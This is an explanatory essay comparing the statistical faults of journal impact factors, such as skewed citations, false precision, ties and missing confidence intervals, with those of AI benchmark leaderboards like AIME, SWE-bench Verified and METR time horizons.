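# Journal impact factors and AI leaderboards: which faults of a single-number ranking carry over

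## How an impact factor and a leaderboard score are calculated

A journal's impact factor, calculated each year, is roughly the average number of times other publications cited its recent papers. An AI leaderboard is a public list of AI models ranked by a score, usually from a test. Both rankings are made by averaging many small results and sorting the averages. Researchers have criticised the impact factor for decades, and several of their complaints concern the averaging and ranking more than the citations, so they might apply to leaderboards too. This matters because, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, such test results have become the main evidence for deploying AI systems in high-stakes settings.

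### The impact factor

Clarivate, a data and analytics company, publishes impact factors once a year in a product called Journal Citation Reports. The edition of June 2026 has metrics for 22,643 journals in 254 subject categories, according to Clarivate (2026). It gives impact factors for 2025, the last complete year of data. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) has the formula:

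$$\text{impact factor for 2025} = \frac{\text{citations in 2025 to what the journal published in 2023 and 2024}}{\text{articles and reviews the journal published in 2023 and 2024}}$$

Suppose a journal published 90 articles and reviews in 2023 and 110 in 2024, and publications from 2025 cited its output from those two years 600 times. Its 2025 impact factor is 600 / 200 = 3.0.

Larivière and Sugimoto (2018), in *The Journal Impact Factor*, recomputed the 2016 impact factor of the biology journal *Cell* from the underlying citation database. They found 26,570 citations to 869 articles and reviews, which gives an impact factor of 30.575. The official figure was 30.410.

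The numerator of the impact factor counts citations to everything in the journal, including editorials, letters and news, but the denominator counts only articles and reviews. Clarivate concedes on its help page *Journal Impact Factor (JIF)* that the result is "not a strict mathematical average". It can differ substantially from a true average for magazines with a lot of front matter. *Nature* had an official impact factor of 40.140 for 2016, but Larivière and Sugimoto got 33.243 when they counted only citations they could match to an article or review. Part of that gap comes from citations that couldn't be matched because they contained errors, and most of those citations were probably to articles and reviews. Across all journals the two versions track each other closely (an R² of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit), so treating the impact factor as an average over papers does little harm.

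Eugene Garfield and Irving Sher proposed the impact factor in 1963, and Garfield's Institute for Scientific Information published the first Journal Citation Reports with the 1975 edition of its citation index, covering about 2,400 journals. Garfield expected librarians to use the reports to decide which journals to buy, and researchers to use them to decide where to publish. Both groups still do, and publishers use them to monitor competitors.

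The impact factor draws most of its criticism for being used to judge people. *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure* (McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues, 2019) examined promotion and tenure documents from a representative sample of US and Canadian universities, and found that 40% of the research-intensive institutions mentioned the impact factor in theirs. Some universities have paid researchers a bonus for a paper in any journal with an impact factor above 15, according to the Leiden Manifesto (2015), a set of ten principles for research evaluation by Hicks, Wouters and colleagues. Times Higher Education's *Journal impact factors still exert ‘undue influence’* (2026) reports on a survey of almost 500 biology researchers who had recently sat on grant, hiring or promotion panels. Most still relied on impact factors and similar proxies to assess applicants'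 work. Clarivate itself says that its journal indicators are not meant for assessing individual researchers or articles.

### Items, benchmarks and leaderboards

The smallest unit of an AI benchmark is the item, a question or task that is scored separately. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, which evaluators give to several models. A short example is the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. LLM Stats' *AIME 2026* describes the benchmark as all 30 problems from that year's two papers, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer, which makes marking easy. In some other benchmarks, each item is a much larger piece of software work that a model has to carry out on a computer, and an automatic test checks whether it passed.

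If a model gets 24 of 30 questions right, its score is 24 / 30 = 80%. This is an average in exactly the sense in which 3.0 was one. Give each right answer a 1 and each wrong answer a 0, add them up, and divide by the number of questions. In symbols, both numbers are

$$\bar{x} = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n}{n}$$

For the journal, $n$ is the number of papers and each $x$ is one paper's citation count (ignoring stray citations to editorials). For the model, $n$ is the number of items and each $x$ is 0 or 1. Jiang and colleagues compare publishing only the total to reporting an exam average without the answers to the individual questions.

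A leaderboard then ranks the models by score. In April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was first on Vals AI's *AIME* page with 98.13%, followed by OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and a model called Muse Spark, both with 96.88%. Clarivate similarly ranks the journals in each subject category by impact factor, with the highest at rank 1, and divides each list into quartiles.

Many leaderboards average again, combining the results of several benchmarks into a single score called a composite index, with weights that the index's makers choose. If a model scores 80% on a benchmark with a weight of three quarters and 40% on one with a weight of one quarter, its index is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70. A prominent example is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Version 5.0.1, described in the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, combines nine benchmarks in four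 equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The smallest benchmark has 40 questions and the largest has 3,000.

One component of the index is an Elo rating rather than a share of right answers. An Elo rating rises and falls with wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Artificial Analysis rescales it to run from 0 to 1 before averaging. The result is one number per model, and readers see a ranking. In June 2026, an earlier version of the index had Claude Fable 5 in first place with 60, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 56 and GPT-5.5 with 55 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

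### The statistics of an average

If ten papers have 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 16 citations, their mean, or ordinary average, is 30 citations divided by ten papers, which is 3.0. The median is the middle value when the papers are put in order of citations. Here it is 1.5, halfway between the fifth and sixth values. The paper with 16 citations raises the mean so much that seven of the ten papers fall below it. This distribution is skewed, meaning that most of the values are close together at one end and a few lie far towards the other.

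The standard deviation measures how far individual values typically lie from their mean. The squares of the papers' distances from 3.0 add up to 202. Dividing by one less than the number of papers gives 202 / 9 = 22.4, and the square root of that is 4.7 citations, more than the mean itself. For items marked right or wrong, the standard deviation is very nearly $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of right answers, so for the model with 24 out of 30 it is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.4$.

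The calculations so far describe only the papers or answers at hand. Using them to learn about a larger group, called the population, introduces uncertainty, because only part of that group, the sample, has been observed. Thirty exam questions, for example, can count as a sample of all the questions the examiners might have set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, bases a method for analysing AI tests on this assumption. He treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from an infinite, unseen pool, because people usually want to measure the underlying skill, and the particular questions are only a means of doing so.

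A benchmark score can describe how a model does on the questions in the benchmark, or it can estimate how the model would do on a larger set of questions from which those are assumed to be a random sample. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of evaluation guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats these as separate targets that need separate calculations. Random sampling is harder to accept as an assumption for journals. Antonoyiannakis (2018), in *Impact Factors and the Central Limit Theorem*, models a journal as a random sample of all published papers, while granting that real editors and referees choose papers on purpose.

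If there is a population, a different sample from it would have given a somewhat different average. The standard error is the typical distance between the average of a sample and the average of the population:

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For a score of 24 out of 30, the standard error is 0.4 / √30 = 0.073, or 7.3 percentage points. The standard deviation measures how much single papers or single answers vary, so collecting more of them does not shrink it. The standard error measures the uncertainty in their average, which shrinks with the square root of the number collected. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many questions, so a model that scores 80% on 120 questions has a standard error of 3.7 points. Cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

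A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The usual version has a rate of 95%, and Miller gives the standard recipe:

$$\text{95% confidence interval} = \text{average} \pm 1.96 \times \text{standard error}$$

For the model with 24 right answers out of thirty, the 95% confidence interval is 80% ± 14.3 percentage points, or about 66% to 94%. If evaluators repeatedly drew thirty new questions and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the population average. The 95% is not the probability that this particular interval contains that average.

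The 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem. The averages of many samples of the same size form a bell-shaped curve around the population average, even when the individual values don't. The curve is closer to a bell when the samples are larger. In a bell curve, 95% of the values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. Antonoyiannakis gives 30 as a common rule of thumb for a large enough sample and warns that highly skewed data need more.

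The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by repeated random sampling. A computer draws one of the thirty results (24 ones and 6 zeros) at random, records it, puts it back, and continues until it has recorded thirty draws. Some results will be drawn more than once and others never, so the new average may be 73% or 87% instead of 80%. The computer repeats this whole process ten thousand times. The standard deviation of the resulting averages is about 7.3 points, which matches the formula, and the range that holds the middle 95% of them is a confidence interval.

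Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, because the formula is enough. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities that have no convenient formula, such as a model's position in a ranking. An evaluator can repeatedly redraw the questions, recompute every model's score and sort the models again to see how often the order changes.

### The complaints about the impact factor

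Larivière and Sugimoto list the technical faults that scholars find in the impact factor: the skewness of citations, false precision, the absence of confidence intervals, and a mismatch between the numerator and denominator. The mismatch comes from how Clarivate counts citations, and it has no counterpart in a score of 24 out of 30, where every point comes from a question counted in the total. The other three faults could in principle affect any average.

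The complaint about skewness goes back to Per Seglen, who showed in the 1990s that only a small fraction of a journal's articles have citation counts near the journal's mean. A committee that judges an article by its journal's average will therefore be wrong about most articles. In *Deep Impact*, Brembs and colleagues (2013) call the mean "clearly inappropriate" for such data and suggest a measure such as the median, but add that nobody knew whether switching would make journal rankings better at predicting anything. Waltman and Traag (2017), in *Use of the journal impact factor for assessing individual articles*, reopened the question of whether the objection to judging articles by their journal's average is statistically sound. The corresponding question for a leaderboard is whether a few unusual items can largely determine the average, as a few highly cited papers can for a journal.

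For decades the impact factor was published to three decimal places, which Hicks and Wouters attributed to a wish to avoid ties. They thought the randomness of citation counts justified only one decimal place, which is what Clarivate now prints. A leaderboard score based on thirty questions supports fewer digits than one based on three thousand.

The Leiden Manifesto also asks the makers of indicators to publish error bars wherever they can quantify the error, but the impact factor has never had any. A leaderboard could show an interval next to each score, but its makers would first have to decide which population the interval refers to and whether the formula above suits a small test or a comparison between two models.

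The last complaint is that readers make too much of small differences. Hicks and Wouters see no sense in distinguishing journals by very small differences in impact factor, but a ranking puts one journal above another however small the difference, unless they tie. Miller finds a similar "highest number is best" mentality in the testing of AI models, where testers customarily put the top score in bold without checking whether the lead could be due to chance. A model that scores 56 might fall behind one that scores 55 if both were tested on another set of questions.

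## What one paper or one test item does to the average

### How unevenly citations fall

In most journals, a small share of papers receives most of the citations. Seglen (1992) found that the most-cited 15% of a journal's articles received half of its citations, and the most-cited half received nearly 90%. In a journal with 100 papers and 300 citations, the top 15 papers would then average ten citations and the bottom 50 about 0.6. The journal's mean of 3.0 is about five times the average for the bottom half.

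Seglen studied three biochemical journals, but studies of other journals have found similar results. *The "impact factor" revisited* mentions one that confirmed his figures for two cardiovascular journals and another that found a quarter of *Nature*'s papers generated 89% of its citations in 2004. For all journals combined, Bornmann (2017) found that the top 10% of papers accounted for nearly half of the citation impact in 2010. That share ranged from 40.6% in agricultural sciences to 68.5% in the humanities.

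In 2016 Larivière and eight colleagues, several of them journal editors and publishers, released the citation distributions of eleven journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *PLOS ONE*. In each journal, 65–75% of the papers had fewer citations than its impact factor. *Exposing the data behind the impact factor highlights its limitations*, by team member Patterson, adds that the distributions overlapped, with most papers in every journal having between 0 and 25 citations. The team wanted every journal to publish its distribution next to its impact factor. Clarivate now includes these distributions in Journal Citation Reports.

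Phil Davis, a publishing consultant writing in The Scholarly Kitchen (2016), doubted that charts would change anyone's habits. He compared two of the eleven journals, *eLife* and *PLOS Biology*, whose means were 8.147 and 7.856. Both had a median of 6, and the middle half of the papers in each had between 3 and 10 citations. After he allowed for publication dates, the differences were insignificant. Davis thought readers could have learned as much from the two similar impact factors, with far less effort.

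That is less convincing when one paper has moved the average. *Psychological Science* had an impact factor of 4.543 for 2012, up from 4.431 the year before. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Journal Impact Factors*, this came from 2,344 citations to 516 papers. The median was 3 and the commonest count was 0, which about 15% of the papers had. One paper, on false-positive findings in psychology, had 69 citations, and the next had 27. The association's columnist wondered whether the top paper had caused the rise. Without it the journal would have had 2,275 citations to 515 papers, or 4.417, slightly less than the year before. (The 2011 figure presumably had a top paper of its own.)

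### The formula for one paper

Antonoyiannakis (2019), in *Impact Factor volatility to a single paper*, worked out the general case. A journal with $N$ papers and an impact factor of $f$ has $fN$ citations. If it publishes one more paper, with $c$ citations, its impact factor changes by

$$\frac{fN + c}{N+1} - f = \frac{c - f}{N+1}$$

In his example, a journal with 50 papers and an impact factor of 3 publishes a paper that receives 100 citations. The journal now has 250 citations to 51 papers, which raises its impact factor by 63%, to 4.902. If the journal had 500 papers instead, the same paper would raise its impact factor only to 3.194, and with 50,000 papers, only to 3.002.

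A paper with no citations would lower the 50-paper journal's impact factor by 3/51, or 0.06. The journal therefore has much more to gain from a highly cited paper than to lose from an uncited one. The loss is larger for a journal with a higher impact factor. If a journal has 50 papers and an impact factor of 40, an uncited paper would reduce it by 0.78. Antonoyiannakis thinks this gives the editors of small, highly ranked journals a reason to keep them small and to reject good papers that might not be cited quickly. Philip Campbell, a former editor-in-chief of *Nature*, complained that worrying about the impact factor made additional good papers a burden.

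Antonoyiannakis removed the most cited paper from each of the 11,639 journals in the 2017 Journal Citation Reports, which together had about 3.1 million papers. That paper had raised the average by more than 0.5 for 381 journals and by more than 25% for 818. The top three papers together had raised it by more than 50% for 1,292 journals, about one in ten. In two thirds of all the journals, the top paper had raised the average by no more than 0.1, although 0.1 is a lot for a journal whose average is 0.2.

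These are some of the largest effects he found:

| Journal | Papers in two years | Citations to top paper | Average with it | Average without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CA: A Cancer Journal for Clinicians* | 53 | 3,790 | 240.09 | 171.83 |
| *Journal of Statistical Software* | 171 | 2,708 | 21.63 | 5.82 |
| *Acta Crystallographica C* | 351 | 2,499 | 8.62 | 1.50 |
| *Acta Crystallographica A* | 114 | 637 | 7.62 | 2.05 |
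| *Solid State Physics* | 6 | 19 | 3.83 | 0.80 |

A paper doesn't have to be famous to have a large effect on a journal's average. The top paper in *Solid State Physics* had only 19 citations, but the journal had published six papers.

An earlier and larger case is *Acta Crystallographica A*, whose impact factor for 2009 was 49.926, more than 20 times the previous year's. That put it second among all science journals, ahead of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to The Scientist's *New impact factors yield surprises*. The cause was a 2008 article by George Sheldrick on the history of SHELX, his set of programs for working out crystal structures. Crystallographers had previously cited the unpublished programs, and now they could cite the article instead. The journal's editorial *SHELX makes an impact* (2010) put the article's citations at 6,653. The journal's next most cited article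 had 28, according to JUnQ. The editorial predicted that the impact factor would return to about 2.0–2.5 once the article dropped out of the two-year window.

A single article can also raise a journal's impact factor by citing the journal's own earlier articles. The Embassy of Good Science's *Implications of a Single Highly Cited Article on a Journal* compares the SHELX case with that of *Folia Phoniatrica et Logopaedica*, which published an editorial citing many of its own earlier articles. The Institute for Scientific Information dropped that journal the following year but took no action against *Acta Crystallographica*, where the citations were genuine.

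### Why small journals fill the top and the bottom

A journal's size also affects where it can rank, because the average of a small sample has a larger standard error. Antonoyiannakis applied this to journals in his earlier study, which treats them as random samples.

In the 2017 data, papers had 2.92 citations on average, with a standard deviation of 8.12. If editors picked papers at random, the average for a journal with 50 papers would typically differ from the overall mean by 8.12/√50, or 1.15 citations. For a journal with 5,000 papers, the difference would typically be 0.11. Chance alone would fill both the top and the bottom of the ranking with small journals and leave the large ones in the middle.

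The same effect once misled the Gates Foundation. It began paying to break up large schools after people noticed that many of the best-performing schools were small. Small schools were also unusually common among the worst. The foundation later moved away from the idea.

Real journals show something like this pattern. In 20 years of data, no journal that published more than 2,000 papers a year had an impact factor above 20. Antonoyiannakis also reports that 98.1% of journals with more than 25 papers a year fell inside the limits his theory predicts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because his limits are so wide that they would contain almost any ordinary journal. He set them at four standard errors from the mean and assumed a standard deviation of 25, about three times the 8.12 in his later and fuller data. He also accepts that a journal that stays outside the limits year after year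 has real influence.

His remedy is to divide each journal's distance from the mean by its standard error:

$$\Phi = \frac{f - \mu}{\sigma/\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for all papers in the journal's subject. When they are calculated across all subjects together, a journal with 50 papers and an impact factor of 5.0 gets a Φ of 1.8. A journal with 5,000 papers and an impact factor of 3.5 gets 5.1 and ranks higher, because such a large journal is very unlikely to be even that far from the mean by chance.

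### A defence of the average

Seglen concluded that, because citations are skewed, nobody should judge an article by its journal's average. In *Use of the journal impact factor for assessing individual articles*, Waltman and Traag accept that citations are skewed but deny that the conclusion follows. An evaluator wants to know an article's value, which nobody can observe directly. Citations are only a rough indicator of that value, so an article's own citation count could be a worse guide to it than its journal's average.

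They illustrate this with two journals that publish 100 articles each. Journal A has 80 high-value articles and journal B has 20. Suppose 90% of high-value articles are highly cited and 90% of low-value articles aren't. An evaluator who picks the 100 highly cited articles gets 90 of high value, while one who picks everything in journal A, which has the higher impact factor, gets 80. If both figures are 70% instead, picking the highly cited articles yields 70 of high value, while picking journal A still yields 80.

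Skewed citation counts may reflect large differences in value between a journal's articles. They may also arise among articles of similar value, if those that happen to get a few early citations then attract more as a result. In the second case, much of the luck cancels out in the average, and the impact factor is a fairly accurate guide to the value of each article in the journal. Waltman and Traag see no easy way to tell which explanation is closer to the truth, and they expect the answer to vary with the field, the journal, the time since publication and what the evaluator means by value.

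Skewness alone therefore does not make the impact factor statistically flawed. But this defence applies only to journals with enough papers for chance differences in citations to average out, and half of the journals in the 2017 data had published fewer than 130 papers in two years. Averaging also could not have made an impact factor of 49.926 a fair description of a typical article in *Acta Crystallographica A*.

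### One test item

The arithmetic is simpler for a benchmark that marks each answer right or wrong. On a 50-item benchmark, changing one answer from wrong to right raises a model's score by 1/50, or 2 percentage points, however hard the question is. With $n$ items the change is $1/n$, which is 3.3 points on the 30 questions of AIME 2026 and 0.03 points on a benchmark with 3,000.

Antonoyiannakis's formula also applies when a benchmark adds an item. A model that scores 80% on 50 items gains (1 − 0.8)/51, or 0.4 points, if it gets the 51st right and loses 1.6 points if it gets it wrong. No model's score could change by more than 1/51, or about 2 points. The 50-paper journal's impact factor could rise by 63% because one paper can receive any number of citations.

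Heavy skew therefore doesn't carry over to plain accuracy. Marks can be lopsided, with 95 ones and 5 zeros, but they have no long tail because no two marks can differ by more than 1. The average also determines the number of right and wrong answers. A score of 80% on 50 items means 40 right and 10 wrong, though it doesn't show which 10, whereas many different sets of citation counts have a mean of 3.0. The median, a common suggestion for journals, would be useless for a leaderboard because every model that answers more than half of the items correctly has a median mark of 1.

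The small-journal effect is also absent when every model answers the same items. All the scores then have the same $n$, so no model is more likely to reach the top or the bottom because it took a shorter test. Uncertainty still differs somewhat, since the standard deviation of the marks is 0.5 for a model that gets half of them right and 0.3 for one that gets 90%, but this difference is small compared with the tenfold one between journals with 50 and 5,000 papers. The effect would return on a leaderboard where some models had answered 50 questions and others 5,000. Developers also can't keep the test short the way an editor can keep a journal small, because the makers of the benchmark decide how many items it has.

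### Scores in dollars and hours

A single item can have a larger effect on some AI scores, because their items carry unequal weights or their values have no upper limit. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, released in 2025, has more than 1,400 freelance software jobs worth $1 million in total. The jobs range from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature, and one of the scores is the total pay for the jobs a model completes. The $32,000 job counts for 3.2% of the money, as much as 640 $50 jobs. With equal weights it would count for less than 0.1%. This problem is milder than the one with the SHELX article, because the prices are fixed in advance and are the same for every model.

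Vending-Bench, a 2025 benchmark from Andon Labs, is more like a journal impact factor. A model runs a simulated vending-machine business, and its score is how much the business is worth at the end. Results vary a lot between runs of the same model, so the average depends on how many runs there are and whether one goes unusually well. If four runs end with $1,000 and a fifth with $11,000, the mean is $3,000 and the median is $1,000.

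Time horizons have no upper limit either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated list from a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates how long a task can be before a model's chance of success falls to 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. Models are usually much faster than people at the tasks they can do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours.

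The horizon comes from a curve fitted to the model's successes and failures:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero, so $p$ is one half.

Each attempt still either succeeds or fails, but the tasks no longer count equally. In a curve of this kind, a task gives the most information when the model has an even chance of passing it, and about a thirteenth as much when the model passes it 98% of the time. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* makes this point about Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded on 98% of the 82 tasks that take a person less than four minutes. Since it also succeeded on 94% of the tasks that take a person between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours, the short ones added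 almost nothing to the estimate.

A few long tasks can therefore largely determine the result. *How to game the METR plot* objects that people were drawing large conclusions about AI progress from 14 tasks. In its example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes in March 2025, even though it succeeded on almost 60% of tasks that took one to two hours. It failed every task between two and four hours, and those failures pulled the whole curve down.

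METR limits one source of imbalance by grouping similar tasks into families and weighting each task by one over the square root of its family's size, according to its paper *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. For the confidence interval, METR uses a three-stage bootstrap that randomly draws families, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, and fits the curve again.

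The resulting intervals can be very wide. In January 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is more than four times the estimate, while the lower end is a little over a third of it. The upper end is probably so high because some of the random draws leave out most of the long tasks that the model failed, so few failures remain to lower the curve at long task lengths.

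The same month, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new estimates generally fell inside the old intervals, which suggests that those intervals were about as wide as they needed to be. More tasks should narrow the intervals, but only if the tasks are hard enough for models to fail some. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that by February the best models were close to the limit of the larger set, and METR needed still longer tasks to measure stronger models.

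## Decimal places, ties and what leaderboards print

### From three decimals to one

In *The History and Meaning of the Journal Impact Factor* (2006), Garfield conceded that the precision of the impact factor was "questionable", but pointed out that using three decimal places left fewer journals with the same rank. He thought it hardly mattered whether people quoted the impact factor of the medical journal *JAMA* as 24.8 or 24.831.

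His own article lists 20 biomedical journals to one decimal place, and no two tie. But these are mostly leading journals, with impact factors from 5.9 to 52.4. The Scholarly Kitchen pointed out in 2022 that neighbouring journals in the middle of a subject category often differ by only a hundredth or a thousandth, so their order depends on the last two digits.

Jerome Vanclay, an Australian forestry researcher, called the three decimals "illogical and deceitful" in *Impact Factor* (2012) and compared them to giving a person's weight as 65.432 kg. Some scales can display that, but the reading depends on when the person last ate, what surface the scales stand on and which company made them. An impact factor similarly depends on the database used, the latest corrections and which citations count.

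His example of a small journal is *Mediterranean Politics*. In 2009 it received 21 citations, had an impact factor of 0.677 and ranked 56th. The next year it received 19 citations, had an impact factor of 0.559 and ranked 81st. Dividing citations by impact factor gives 31 papers for the first year and 34 for the second. The journal fell 25 places with two fewer citations and three more papers.

Vanclay also tried and failed to reproduce official impact factors from Web of Science, the citation database behind them. The journal *Forestry* had an official figure of 1.460, from 127 citations to 87 papers. His search found 143 citations, some of them faulty, and he estimated an impact factor between 1.3 and 1.5, depending on how he treated the faulty ones. For the *American Journal of Bioethics*, the official figure was 3.986, but he got values between about 0.4 and 2.0 with different counting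 methods. He concluded that the impact factor should be reported to at most one decimal place, with many journals sharing a rank, and he asked why it came with no statement of its variability.

Publishers and editors had similar complaints. Brooks Hanson, a senior vice president of the American Geophysical Union, wrote in the union's magazine Eos in 2017 that reporting three decimals was "ridiculous and unscholarly" given the true uncertainty. He thought fine distinctions in rank were probably meaningless, at least in the Earth and space sciences. Haymo Ross, the editor-in-chief of *Chemistry – A European Journal*, noted that overlooking one article could change the third decimal of his journal's impact factor, according to ChemistryViews.

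In July 2022, Clarivate announced that it would show impact factors to only one decimal place from the 2023 edition onwards (Clarivate, 2022). It said the change was meant to encourage people to consider other indicators when comparing journals. Its guide to the June 2023 edition listed a different benefit, "Removes false precision". Clarivate removed two digits but did not add an interval, so the change gave readers no new information about how uncertain the remaining digits were.

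Clarivate's change reversed Garfield's old priority, because the company now wanted ties. Nandita Quaderi, the editor-in-chief of Web of Science, told The Scholarly Kitchen to expect many more of them, especially in the lower quartiles. She welcomed this because it would push people towards the other data in Journal Citation Reports. The blog pointed out that not everyone who cares about impact factors has access to those data. Readers without access had relied on the digits and ranks, which were both about to become less informative.

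### How many journals tied

Clarivate's *A primer on ties in the JCR* (2023) illustrates the effect with two subject categories, using impact factors for 2021. These are the figures, with some details from the June 2023 guide:

| Category | Journals | Rank positions with three decimals | Rank positions with one decimal | Journals in a tie with one decimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entomology | 100 | 98 | 42 | 83 |
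| History | 48 | 48 | 27 | 31 |

In entomology, rounding impact factors increased the number of ties from two to 25, many of them between three or more journals. Tied journals share a rank and the next rank is adjusted for them, so if two journals are third, the next one is fifth.

The ties also affect quartiles, which many people use in place of the rank. Clarivate sets a journal's quartile by dividing its rank by the number of journals in the category, so tied journals always end up in the same quartile. In entomology, going from three decimals to one made little difference, changing the quartiles from 25 journals each to 25, 26, 25 and 24. In history, they went from 12 journals each to 14, 10, 14 and 10, so two more journals were in the top quartile without having gained a citation. History is more sensitive because it has fewer journals and their impact factors range only from 0.2 to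 4.9, compared with up to 22.7 in entomology.

### What one citation is worth

An impact factor can take only certain values, because citations come in whole numbers. With 50 papers, each citation adds 1/50, or 0.02, so the impact factor can be 2.44 or 2.46 but nothing in between, and the third decimal is always zero. With 5,000 papers, each citation adds only 0.0002, so one more citation usually doesn't change the first three decimals.

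In Vanclay's data, *Australian Forestry* had an official impact factor of 0.836 from 46 citations, which implies 55 papers. He found only 45 citations when he searched the database himself, which gives 0.818. One doubtful citation therefore changes the second decimal and makes the third irrelevant.

A 2014 test in the journal *Scientometrics* applied this idea to the 2008 edition of Journal Citation Reports. Because one citation is the smallest observable amount of impact, the test recalculated each journal's impact factor with one citation more and one fewer, and checked which decimal place changed. Three decimals were mostly appropriate for about two thirds of the journals. *Comments on the paper of J. M. Campanario* (Egghe, 2014) gives mathematical explanations for some of these results. One rough explanation is that a single citation changes the impact factor of a journal with 100 to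 1,000 papers by 0.001 to 0.01, so it shows up in the third decimal.

This is compatible with Vanclay's objection because the test addresses a different question. It determines how many digits are needed to tell 300 citations from 301. Vanclay objects that another database, or another round of corrections, might have produced 290 or 310. Three decimals can therefore record a count well and still be far too many for judging which of two journals is cited more.

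### Why rounding is not an interval

Removing digits makes an impact factor look less exact, but it doesn't give the reader a range. Journals with impact factors of 2.449 and 2.451 are practically equal, yet Clarivate now prints them as 2.4 and 2.5. Journals with 2.451 and 2.549 are almost fifty times as far apart, but both appear as 2.5.

Rounding can also make a small change in the average look like a large change in rank. Suppose five journals share third place with 2.5 when averages are rounded to one decimal place, and one of them slips from 2.451 to 2.449. Its rounded average is now 2.4, and it falls to seventh, behind the other four. If those four were all above 2.451, it would have been seventh both times with three decimal places.

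At the bottom of the list, rounding is large compared with the impact factor itself. The Scholarly Kitchen gave the example of a journal with 20 papers and one citation. Its average is 0.05, which rounds up to 0.1, twice the true value. With 23 papers the average would be 0.043, and Clarivate prints anything of 0.049 or less as "<0.1".

The main problem is that every journal's impact factor is rounded to the same precision, although the standard error depends heavily on the journal's size. Rounding to one decimal changes an impact factor by at most 0.05. By Antonoyiannakis's method, the standard error is about 1.15 for a journal with 50 papers and 0.04 for one with 50,000. One decimal is therefore about right for the larger journal, but even the digit before the decimal point is uncertain for the smaller one.

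An interval would have shown this difference, and the number of digits would then have mattered much less. An impact factor of 2.449 ± 2.3 would be unlikely to mislead readers, even with three decimal places.

### The smallest difference a benchmark can show

Benchmark scores move in steps too. Each answer on the 30-question AIME is worth 3.33 percentage points, so the three highest possible scores in a single run are 100%, 96.67% and 93.33%.

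These coarse steps matter because the AIME is popular. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined the benchmarks that 11 AI developers highlighted when they announced new models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks highlighted across 139 releases, 63.2% were each used by only one developer. AIME 2025 was among the few in widespread use, so readers can use it to compare models from many developers.

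Some AIME tables nevertheless have much finer scores. A single run on 30 questions, or even 60, can't produce the 98.13% and 96.88% that topped Vals AI's page in April 2026. Both scores are consistent with eight runs on 60 questions, with 471 and 465 correct answers out of 480. The 1.25-point gap between first and second is less than one question is worth in a single run.

Averaging over runs makes the steps smaller. Ten runs on 30 questions give 300 marks and steps of 0.33 points, but the marks are still on the same 30 questions. A model that always solves the same 24 questions and fails the other six scores 80% in every run, and its average after a hundred runs is exactly 80.00%. On 30 different questions from the same examiners, it might get 22 or 27 right. The standard error from the choice of questions is still 7.3 points, as it was after the first run.

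Real models are less consistent than that, so repeated runs reduce the error from a model answering the same question differently each time, but not the error from having only 30 questions. A second decimal obtained this way may correctly describe the model's average on this exam, but it doesn't help predict how the model would do on next year's.

### Checking a score against its number of items

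Because the steps between possible scores are known, a reader can sometimes tell how many of a score's digits contain information. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software problems from public code repositories. A model writes a fix for each problem, and automatic tests check whether it works. According to SWE-bench, the score is the percentage of problems solved, so each problem is worth 0.2 points and one decimal place is enough. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) reports official results such as 76.8% and 75.8%, which correspond to 384 and 379 problems solved.

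Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists its own results on the same 500 problems to two decimal places. The second decimal is zero for all 88 entries because each problem is worth 0.2 percentage points.

The steps between possible scores can also expose a mistake. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes how that research group runs the benchmark, says the group leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they don't run reliably on its computers. It argues that this barely matters, since GPT-5 Mini's official score is 59.9% on all 500 problems and would be 59.8% without the 16. But scores from a single run on 500 problems move in steps of 0.2 points, so 59.9% isn't possible. The two figures are probably swapped, since 299 out of 500 is 59.8% and 290 out of 484 is 59.9%. The difference is still about 0.1 points, so the correction doesn't affect Epoch's argument.

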